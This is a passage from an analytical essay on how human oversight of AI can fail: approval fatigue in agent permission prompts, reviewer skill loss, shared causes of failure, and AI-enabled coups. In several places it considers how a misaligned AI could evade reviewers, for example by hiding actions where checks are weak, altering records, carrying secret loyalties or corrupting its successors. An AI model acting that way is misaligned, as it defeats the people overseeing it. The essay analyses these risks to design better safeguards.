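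The 2024 wording covers only the decision to use the weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment to keep humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers the work of people who check radar warnings or prepare options for a president. The Trump administration kept similar wording in May 2026. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* listed supportive statements by seven nuclear-armed states but found no agreed definitions or limits on how they may use AI in nuclear operations. Russia has opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them.

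These statements are political promises. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow AI launch decisions but have not formally committed to renounce them. After Xi met Donald Trump in September 2026, China's account of the meeting said, in far broader terms, that "AI must be kept under human control". The two countries also agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these measures have no enforcement or verification and argues that they are better understood as ways to reduce suspicion than as arms control. Even reducing suspicion requires people to operate the channel, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds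 Remain Unclear* reported that public statements did not say who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV argued on moral grounds that some decisions must never be delegated. Speaking to AI scientists at the Vatican, he said that decisions affecting human life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight that is effective, informed and responsible (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). He also urged governments to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

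The list is short, but applying it could require people in a very large number of decision roles, which would be closer to the broad strategy. Courts, police forces and immigration offices make decisions about freedom every day, and hospitals make decisions about life. The Pope also included some early steps, warning in the English version quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* that putting someone on a target list or in a border control database risks reducing them to a data point.

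Pope Leo's concerns went beyond total expected harm. He argued that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave the people they harm facing a "faceless entity". On this view, a person should decide whether to imprison someone even if an AI would decide more accurately. The Pope's list of decisions for humans would not shrink as AI became safer, though a list based on leverage could.

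All three lists include a nuclear launch, but none explicitly names approving a training run or releasing a new model. Schulman's definition of a consequential action might include both, and the Pope separately called for independent oversight of how people develop and use AI. The lists most clearly protect a decision that governments already want to keep. They are much less clear about AI development, where automation is advancing quickly and one mistake can spread through every copy of a model.

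### Whether anyone can find leverage in advance

Even a careful list of critical decisions can miss a danger, because many small decisions can add up to a large one. Suppose a government requires human approval for payments above $1 million. An AI system could move $50 million in 51 payments of about $980,000, and no official would see any of them. A monthly limit on total payments would help, unless the system spread the payments across accounts that nobody had linked.

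The same thing can happen without any attempt at evasion. If an agency replaces 5% of its remaining caseworkers with AI each year, it could hire them back after the first year. After 20 years it has only 36% of its original caseworkers, and it may no longer have enough experienced staff to train replacements. No single year's cut would look important enough for a list of critical decisions. AI research could change in a similar way through thousands of choices about the next experiment, even if a director still approved each finished model.

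Advice can also settle a decision before it reaches the official who is supposed to make it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of responses. If every option involves a strike, the commander will order a strike whichever one they choose. The commander could reject the whole menu, but would have only a few minutes to think of an alternative. The Nuclear Threat Initiative similarly says it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders depend on AI assessments to keep up.

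One response is to put people earlier in the process, as the broader American, British and French wording implies. A launch decision may involve one leader and a small number of officers, but informing that decision involves satellite operators, intelligence analysts and the people who maintain their software. The concentrated strategy therefore needs far more people to protect the information behind the final decision than to protect the decision alone.

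Harm can also come from decisions that nobody has listed as critical. The Pentagon plans to connect the command systems for nuclear and conventional forces. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* argues that a cyberattack on conventional operations could then look like a threat to the nuclear arsenal. It also warns that someone could misconfigure software meant mainly for conventional forces and cause an accidental nuclear launch. A planner who puts several people in charge of the launch order might still leave that software unsupervised.

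Defenders of the concentrated strategy reasonably reply that irreversible acts are few and people can list them. The list would include launching a nuclear weapon, publishing a powerful model for anyone to download, releasing an engineered organism and destroying the only copy of vital records. A planner doesn't have to predict every route by which a misaligned system might reach one of these acts, as long as people control a step that every route must pass through. The list doesn't have to be complete either, since in the earlier example it needed to cover only 4% of expected harm to do better than reviewing everything briefly.

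This reply works best for nuclear launch, because a state can build weapons that can't fire without a human action. It is weaker for publishing a model, because a thief or a misaligned agent could copy the model without asking the person who approves releases. It helps little with the agency that loses its caseworkers, where the irreversible step is spread over 20 years. Even at a launch control post, a person who believes a false warning may perform the required action. The reply justifies always requiring human approval for a short list of acts, but not leaving everything else to AI.

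Any such list would also need regular revision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants governments to carry out independent reviews of where their nuclear systems use AI and what new weaknesses it creates. Perry World House argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so agreements made now would apply to capabilities that will keep changing for years. A military list might therefore stay useful between reviews. Claude's share of research leadership at one AI company rose from under 1% to about 26% in six months, so a list there could be out of date before an annual review began.

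## How many checks one person can do well

The example with 10,000 hours of review assumed that the catch rate depends only on the time a person spends on each decision. Experiments suggest that the number of requests matters too. As requests multiply, people pay less attention and approve out of habit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Over months or years, reviewers may also lose skills they no longer use.

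### Approval as a habit

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, originally prompted users to approve its actions one at a time. In August 2026 the company made an automated check the default for most individual and team plans, and supported the change with an experiment reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being tested. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. An automated check stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

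Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than track the same people as they tire. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because even fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

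The testers added very little to the automated check. They stopped only six of the 116 commands it let through, which would raise the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they would have stopped about 16. This is evidence against the idea that people make different mistakes from machines, though these commands were openly dangerous. A misaligned system might choose harmful actions that look ordinary to a checker built from a similar model, and the experiment didn't test whether people would notice those.

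Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result, since permission prompts slow its customers down. The testers also had no code of their own at risk. But Anthropic's records of ordinary use also suggest that people approve by reflex. Users reject 3% of single permission requests, compared with 39% of the whole plans Claude presents.

That difference fits the idea that people check requests more carefully when there are fewer of them and each matters more. It could also reflect taste, because a programmer may reject a safe plan after thinking of a neater design. A single command gives the programmer less to disagree with, and most commands are probably harmless.

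Habit can make people pay less attention well before they are tired. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on computer warnings, describes an experiment in which people's attention to a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Brain scans show a similar effect. According to *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, nerve cells respond less to a repeated stimulus, which may help explain why people ignore familiar warnings.

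Approving without reading can even be a sensible use of time. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous and a careful check takes 30 seconds. A reviewer who checked every request would come across a dangerous one about once in every 83 hours of checking. Someone who approved everything would be right 99.99% of the time, and might work for years before seeing a reason to change. Harmful requests from a system with a hidden aim could be even rarer.

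Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and found that automatic approval contributed to 80. In another 31, the approval prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

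People who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems. That is reasonable when they can undo a mistake, but interrupting Claude after an irreversible action is too late.

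### How long the queue should be

If reviewers tire, sending them more requests could let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled each action as safe, needing approval or dangerous enough to block, and an AI model gave most a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead.

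The reviewer is perfect for the first *C* reviews and then becomes less reliable. At review number *n*, the catch rate is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With a capacity *C* of 25, the reviewer catches every harmful action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onward. Turan tried three capacities and looked for the share of actions to send to the reviewer that would let the least danger through.

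| Reviews before tiring | Best share to send | Danger let through at the best share | Danger let through when sending everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending the reviewer every request was worse than sending 64–72% of them. In this model, even harmless requests use up the reviewer's attention. Once the reviewer has begun to tire, each extra request lowers the catch rate on later ones by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. If 20 dangerous actions come later in the queue, one needless request could cause the reviewer to miss an average of 0.4 more of them.

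Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and the result follows from that assumption. If the reviewer never tired, sending them everything would be best. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands early on. The model shows how a queue can be too long, but an organisation can't use it to decide how long its own queue should be.

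Some real reviewers don't seem to tire this way. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues studied 360 specialists who read mammograms from more than a million women in England (*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, 2024). The specialists' cancer detection rate did not fall as they read 200 women's images without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms.

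This challenges a belief that dates from the Second World War, when radar operators began missing submarines after about 30 minutes. Laboratory experiments have often found the same decline, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that the participants know no patient will die if they make a mistake. A Norwegian study of ordinary screening found a small fall in cancers detected over the first 100 cases, so the English result may not hold everywhere.

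The English specialists chose their own pace and breaks, and their whole job was to find cancer, whereas a programmer who gets a permission prompt is usually trying to finish something else. Screening found cancer in fewer than 1% of the women, so the rarity of real problems doesn't by itself explain the programmers' carelessness. A government might therefore gain more by employing trained, full-time reviewers than by cutting the number of requests. However, a misaligned AI, unlike a tumour, might learn what reviewers tend to overlook.

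### What time and evidence add

People also need to see what a request will do. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

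Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 such decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. People who saw only a bare prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests and took a median of 16 seconds per decision. Another group saw the user's original instruction, the relevant history and a statement of the combined effect. They approved 24% of the unsafe requests and took a median of 33 seconds, but they also refused more of the safe requests, 14% compared with 8%.

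More evidence raised the catch rate from 45% to 76% but doubled the time each check took. In an hour, a reviewer could make about 221 quick checks or 108 thorough ones. If one request in 100 were harmful and the catch rates stayed the same, the reviewer would stop an average of 0.99 harmful requests per hour with quick checks and 0.82 with thorough ones. So quick checks would be slightly better if every request were equally dangerous and reviewers didn't get tired.

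Thorough checks do better when the reviewer can pick out the more dangerous requests. The reviewer has time to check about half of the requests thoroughly, and that half must contain about 59% of the expected harm for thorough checks to do as well as quick checks of every request. Reaching 59% doesn't require much skill at choosing, unless the AI can move its harmful actions into the unchecked half. Fatigue would probably lower this threshold, since a reviewer doing quick checks makes twice as many decisions.

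Reducing the number of prompts may not by itself make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who approved or denied each action blocked 59.6% of those seven, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

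Several differences could explain the better result. Yan described each action in plain words, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious.

A second group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They saw only about 11 prompts on average, but blocked just 40% of the out-of-bounds actions. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask them first, and they usually said yes when it did. It isn't clear why this group was more permissive, because Yan had assigned some of them without randomisation and the conditions differed in several ways. Some of their approvals may also have been deliberate. All 31 people in this group who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and many travellers would want that help.

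### Careful checks that still fail

Even with few things to check, people can miss a problem when nothing flags it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 participants to build six short Python functions with a coding agent. For each participant, two of the agent's functions were correct, two had a visible defect that made the built-in checks fail, and two had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

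Participants readily identified the visible defects, unsurprisingly, since a comment explained each failure and they could not hand over the code until the checks passed. They found and fixed the silent defects in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have given little warning.

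The silent defects are the better comparison for undetected misalignment, since in both cases every available test passes. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a participant could find the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero.

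Participants did some checking beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 tasks, but they produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they had the evidence and didn't realise what it meant. Extra effort was little use unless they knew what might be wrong. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people.

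Feedback seems to have helped participants fix silent defects. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done, and the share they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They chose better tests and understood the results better, but didn't check more often. The extra alertness may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. That last figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence.

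The overall rate also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task, and a hidden aim could be much harder to find than either kind of defect. Participants had only six tasks, so fatigue probably doesn't explain most of the misses, and giving them fewer decisions would not have taught them what to look for.

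### Skills that fade

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice but still has to step in when the machine fails, often in an unusually difficult case. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in the same way when people supervise AI agents.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that poor reviews could make the AI itself worse, because developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate models. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training could reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer's job harder. An agent that could predict what reviewers rarely inspect could also hide its failures there. They base this argument on earlier research on automation and AI, and did not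 test the whole feedback loop.

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill after they start using AI comes from Poland. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors whose clinics had begun using AI routinely, and compared the colonoscopies they performed without it before and after the change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of these procedures before and 22.4% after, a large fall in a few months.

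But the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also points out that the number of adenomas per colonoscopy didn't fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of procedures before they had AI and 27.2% after they lost it. The margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. A few months of AI help would also reveal little about the effects of relying on it for a decade.

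The danger may be greater for people who never learn the skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned a new programming library. Those with AI help scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In other trials with 1,222 people in total, AI help improved immediate performance, but people did worse when they later worked alone. The decline was mostly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In a study of 211 people, however, access to an assistant led to higher scores on a later test without it, and those who had asked it to explain ideas gained most. The effect seems to depend on whether people still do the thinking.

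Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also think AI is changing too quickly for people to catch up. The second point seems stronger, because mammogram readers have had decades to get good at one stable task, but a reviewer of AI agents may face a new model with new kinds of mistakes every few months.

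Regular practice without AI could slow the loss of skill. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* compares this to requiring pilots to fly regularly without autopilot. Keeping some decisions fully human would serve the same purpose, but it takes far more working time than a veto because people have to do the job themselves.

### Many reviewers and rare decisions

This evidence favours giving each person fewer, weightier checks, provided somebody can tell which requests matter. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to working systems. But an agency can also reduce each person's workload by putting more people in decision roles. If it has 10,000 requests a day and 100 reviewers, each gets 100 requests. With 1,000 reviewers, each gets ten, so nobody reaches the 50th prompt.

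A society that follows the broad strategy could therefore have millions of fairly fresh reviewers. A doctor might consider AI advice for 15 patients a day, and a voter makes a few choices every few years. Other roles would be much more tiring, such as a clerk approving hundreds of similar claims. Even fresh reviewers can review poorly, as Anthropic's testers did, so spreading the work solves only part of the problem.

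These experiments also don't show that a general or a minister with days to decide would catch more. Such a person could question advisers, ask for new evidence and delay the decision, which the testers couldn't do in the same way. In the Python tasks, participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code, so it isn't clear how much the extra time helped them find the defect.

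People also get little practice at decisions they rarely make. An official who approves two training runs a year won't tire of approving them, but could work for a decade without seeing a harmful one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If an official reviewed 20 faulty proposals a year as exercises and caught 12, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. The exercises would also give the official practice, but they could include only errors that somebody already knows how to make. The catch rate for a hidden aim might be much lower.

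## How a few human roles can all fail

Suppose a harmful act needs approval from four people in turn, and each catches 90% of such acts. If their mistakes are independent, all four miss it once in 10,000 attempts (0.1 to the fourth power). Now suppose the same four people each guard a different route to disaster. If a misaligned system tries all four routes, all four people stop it only 66% of the time (0.9 to the fourth power), so it gets through by at least one route about a third of the time.

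The concentrated strategy mostly resembles the second case, because AI development, security, military command and resource allocation are largely separate routes. An AI agent with stolen administrator credentials can shut down a power grid without an officer's order, and a model can corrupt its successor's training without a treasury official's signature. The routes overlap in places. A stolen copy of a model needs chips to run on, so if the security officer misses the theft, an official who controls access to large data centres might still stop the copy from running.

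Adding people to every route helps a great deal, as long as their mistakes stay independent.

| People on each route | People in total | One route holds | All four routes hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 90% | 66% |
| 2 | 8 | 99% | 96% |
| 3 | 12 | 99.9% | 99.6% |

The 66% figure also depends on the system being able to try every route before anyone reacts. If it tries one route at a time, and the first person to catch it can have it shut down everywhere, it has to succeed on the first attempt, which happens 10% of the time. Officials therefore need a quick way to warn one another. Otherwise a security officer might revoke one agent's credentials while copies of the same model go on advising generals. The officer would also have to recognise the agent's bad decision as a sign of misalignment, which is hard when AI systems make ordinary mistakes every day.

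### Causes that officials share

Engineers call failures with a shared cause *common cause failures*. In their university lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen warn that such failures can undo the benefit of backup parts. The nuclear industry led the work on this problem. Its engineers had installed duplicate safety equipment on the assumption that each unit would fail separately, but they learned from experience that a single design flaw or maintenance mistake could disable several units together.

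The simplest way to estimate the effect is the beta-factor model. Let *q* be the probability that one check fails, and *β* the share of those failures that come from a cause affecting every check. With *n* checks in sequence, the probability that all of them fail is roughly

P = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

For the four officials, *q* is 0.1. If half of each official's failures have a shared cause, the first term is 0.05, so all four fail together about 5% of the time. That is 500 times the rate for independent officials, which is one in 10,000. Even if only 1% of their failures had a shared cause, all four would fail together at about 11 times the independent rate.

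When officials guard separate routes, a shared cause of failure makes it more likely that every route holds, but also more likely that all of them fail at once. Suppose four officials each guard one route and catch 90% of harmful decisions. If they fail independently, every route holds in about 66% of cases. If each still catches 90% overall but a shared cause opens all four routes at once in one case in 20, every route holds in about 77% of cases, because more of the failures happen on the same occasions. A country that could recover from a stolen model or an emptied treasury, but not from both while also losing control of its weapons, should prefer independent failures.

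One likely shared cause of failure is an AI system that prepares every official's briefing. The US military had something close to this arrangement. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model the government had authorised for classified settings until early 2026. People may also be poor at resisting a bad briefing. The military news site Defense One (2026) described Wharton research in which people relied on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. Senior officials have staff who can question a briefing, but this helps little if the staff consult the same AI.

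The roles can also fail together if a single office appoints everyone who holds them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher Tom Davidson describes how a head of state can fill the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nobody is left to object. His main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-20th century that observers widely considered authoritarian by 2020. Similarly, four officials whom one president can dismiss provide little more protection than one. Staggered terms would help. If each official served eight years and one term ended every two years, a president elected for four years could normally choose only two of them.

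A crisis can also rush every official at once. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that the United States struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran, with help from an AI command system called Maven. One was an elementary school in Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, mostly children. The likely reason was outdated data, though Maven's part in the mistake remains unclear. If one officer had approved every target that day, the officer would have had about 86 seconds for each target. Using more officers gives each of them more time, but none can tell from an outdated record that the building is now a school.

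A misaligned system might be able to start a crisis rather than wait for one, if it prepared intelligence for two hostile governments or could break into their warning systems.

### Petrov and the Chinese ship

In 1983 a Soviet computer system warned that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the warning false and decided not to tell his superiors that an attack was under way. Keating suggests that people who want a human in charge of nuclear decisions presumably have someone like Petrov in mind.

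Petrov had information from outside the warning system. He later said he had expected a real American attack to involve far more than the five missiles on his screen. He also knew that the satellite system was new and might be unreliable, and radar operators had not seen any missiles. Without that information, he would have had little reason to doubt the computer.

The officers in a more recent case had much less information. During the war with Iran in spring 2026, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

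*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst also had AI write up the conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the military circulated the report. The familiar format apparently made the conclusion look like ordinary intelligence work.

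Commanders treated the report as accurate. Armed troops got ready to board and aircraft took off. According to CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials did not examine the report more closely until just before the operation. They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war".

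Everyone who relied on the finished report had the same evidence, all of which came through one chatbot. The analyst could have checked the conclusion against the underlying intelligence, but apparently either didn't or missed the mistake. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing far less of where the data came from.

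A second report is much more useful when it comes from an independent source. Suppose, for illustration, that one ship in 1,000 carries nuclear parts, and that AI-assisted reports flag 90% of those ships and 1% of the others. Only about 8% of flagged ships are carrying the parts, because harmless ships are so much more common. If an independent source of the same accuracy also flags a ship, the probability that it is carrying the parts rises to about 89%. But if the second report only restates the first, the probability stays at about 8%, even though the commander now has two reports that agree.

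A late check worked in the Chinese ship case, since people stopped the operation before anyone boarded, but it is hard to say how reliable such checks are. Nobody has publicly explained what made the officials look again, and CNN relied on anonymous sources. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to those sources, similar errors had happened before and the military had no joint guidelines for catching them. Petrov is famous because he made the right decision, and one success can't show how often other officers would have done the same.

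Both mistakes were also accidents, as far as anyone knows. A misaligned system whose goal was for the boarding to go ahead might have altered the records that officials would consult to investigate further. To guard against this, an official needs at least one source that the system can't change, such as a phone call to someone who watched the ship being loaded.

### When the official is the danger

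People in critical roles can also do harm deliberately. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without human helpers, who may refuse orders. Davidson adds in the AXRP interview that leaders usually need an ideology or a plausible justification to keep their supporters, which limits how openly they can grab power. Leaders would not need to justify themselves to an obedient AI workforce.

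Forethought describes three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to one person. A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover, break into military systems or design new weapons.

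Secret loyalty is the hardest of these for outside officials to notice. In Forethought's example, a chief executive replaces the company's staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next model secretly loyal. That model makes its successor secretly loyal too, and eventually the military buys these systems. They pass their security tests because they have had ample opportunity to prepare. To outsiders, this looks the same as undetected misalignment, although the chief executive knows about it.

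In its April 2025 report, Forethought thought it would be very difficult to insert such a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because doing so took a lot of technical work. This protection weakens as AI takes over that work, which has begun to happen at Anthropic.

A coup may need only a small part of the armed forces. Davidson cites *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and so join whichever side they expect to win. This is why coup leaders try to capture radio stations and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, even soldiers who dislike the coup may go along with it.

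A shared AI adviser could serve the same purpose as the radio station. In one of Forethought's scenarios, several companies sell strategic advice to the military, but one system is better than the rest, so most personnel use it. A few officers hack it and have it tell everyone that the coup already has broad military support. Buying from several companies did not prevent a single point of failure, because most personnel chose the same system.

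The danger one official poses depends on whether that official can start an action or only block it. Suppose each of four officials has a 2% chance over ten years of trying to use AI forces to seize power. If any one of them can give the order alone, the chance that somebody tries is about 8%. If all four must agree and their motives are unrelated, the chance that all four are willing is about one in six million. As with the checks at the start, a shared cause would make the real chance much higher. For example, a president who appointed all four for their loyalty might need to persuade only one of them, or none.

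Requiring agreement can also block legitimate orders. If each official is unreachable or wrongly refuses 5% of the time, all four officials approve a necessary order only 81% of the time. An army under attack might reasonably find that unacceptable. It could allow one officer to order limited defensive action and require more signatures for larger operations. Forethought similarly suggests requiring more approvals for larger changes to the weapons' objectives.

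### Dividing control of the AI

Forethought recommends buying military AI from several suppliers so that a single company with a secret loyalty in its systems can't take over the whole force. The suppliers would also have to use AI from different developers to design their products. Otherwise one developer could compromise all of them.

Having several suppliers makes it more likely that at least one is compromised, but less likely that all of them are. If each supplier has a 5% chance of hiding a secret loyalty, a country with one supplier has a 5% chance of losing control of its whole AI force. With four independent suppliers, each providing a quarter of the force, there is about a 19% chance that at least one is compromised and about a one in 160,000 chance that all four are.

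That is a good trade only if the remaining systems resist. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that secretly loyal systems making up 10% of a military AI force could be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis. One supplier's quarter of the force is well above that share. The other three suppliers' systems must therefore be free of secret loyalties and also defend the lawful government, either because someone can order them to or because they already have instructions to. Giving them instructions in advance creates another danger, because an AI force could misjudge which government is lawful.

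The suppliers may also be less independent than the contracts suggest, because AI models from different companies often make similar mistakes.

An AI supplier can protect against abuse by setting conditions on how a government uses its products. Forethought argues that such conditions are hard to remove because a government can't change them alone. But a government can stop using the supplier's products, as a dispute in early 2026 showed. Fortune reported that Anthropic would not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon refused any limits beyond the law. President Trump then ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out.

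The government couldn't rewrite the terms, but it could stop using Claude. The six-month period suggests that this was inconvenient so soon after Claude had been the only authorised model. With several approved suppliers, a government could more easily switch to one that accepted its demands. Having several suppliers therefore protects against a disloyal one but weakens each supplier's refusal, unless the law imposes the same conditions on all of them.

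Another remedy is to divide command. Forethought suggests that different officers could each control a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could use a large force only through human subordinates. Alternatively, orders to a large force could require approval from several senior officials, and a court could veto unlawful ones. Forethought also wants a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't rely on the AI's judgement.

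The dividing line should probably depend on what a force could do rather than how many machines it has. A thousand surveillance drones may be less useful for a coup than 50 armed robots stationed in the capital. Forethought makes the same point about factories, and wants close oversight of any plant that could quickly switch from making civilian robots to making weapons.

Separate bodies would watch the people in charge. Forethought wants AI companies to share information about their models' capabilities and use with the executive, independent auditors and legislators from all major parties. Inside the companies, different human teams should control different stages of development, even when AI could do all the work. Developers should also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model to show whether anyone alters it. The fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty someone inserted during training,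 so auditors would also need access to the training data and code.

Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay against putting any single entity in charge of AI, attributes America's survival to checks and balances rather than to the virtue of its presidents. But a legislative committee, a court and an auditor are three separate checks only if they answer to different people. If one leader has chosen them all, they may provide only one check.

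Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of these protections, but still expects the protections to help. Other powerful people would lose influence if they were removed and might resist, and some leaders would consider a coup only if an easy opportunity arose. The second argument seems reasonable for an ambitious executive who stumbles on unsupervised access to powerful AI, but it hardly applies to a leader who has already spent years weakening the courts.

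Giving more people access to dangerous AI makes it harder for one person to monopolise it for a coup, but easier for a spy to steal it. Forethought acknowledges that a single national AI project could improve security and reduce the pressure to race. It still opposes centralisation unless other risks make it necessary, because a secret loyalty or security flaw in that project could affect every system the government uses.

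### Why having only a few people can help

A government can look after a few officials much better than millions. It can investigate each official's background and finances, train them with realistic exercises, give them bodyguards and record their decisions for later review. If this costs $500,000 a year per person, it would cost $20 million a year for 40 officials and $500 billion a year for a million clerks.

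Better training could matter a lot when four officials each guard a separate route. Increasing each official's catch rate from 90% to 97% would raise the chance that all four routes stay secure from 66% to 89%. Vetting could also lower the chance that an official abuses the role, and close monitoring might reveal a bribe or a threat before the official acted on it.

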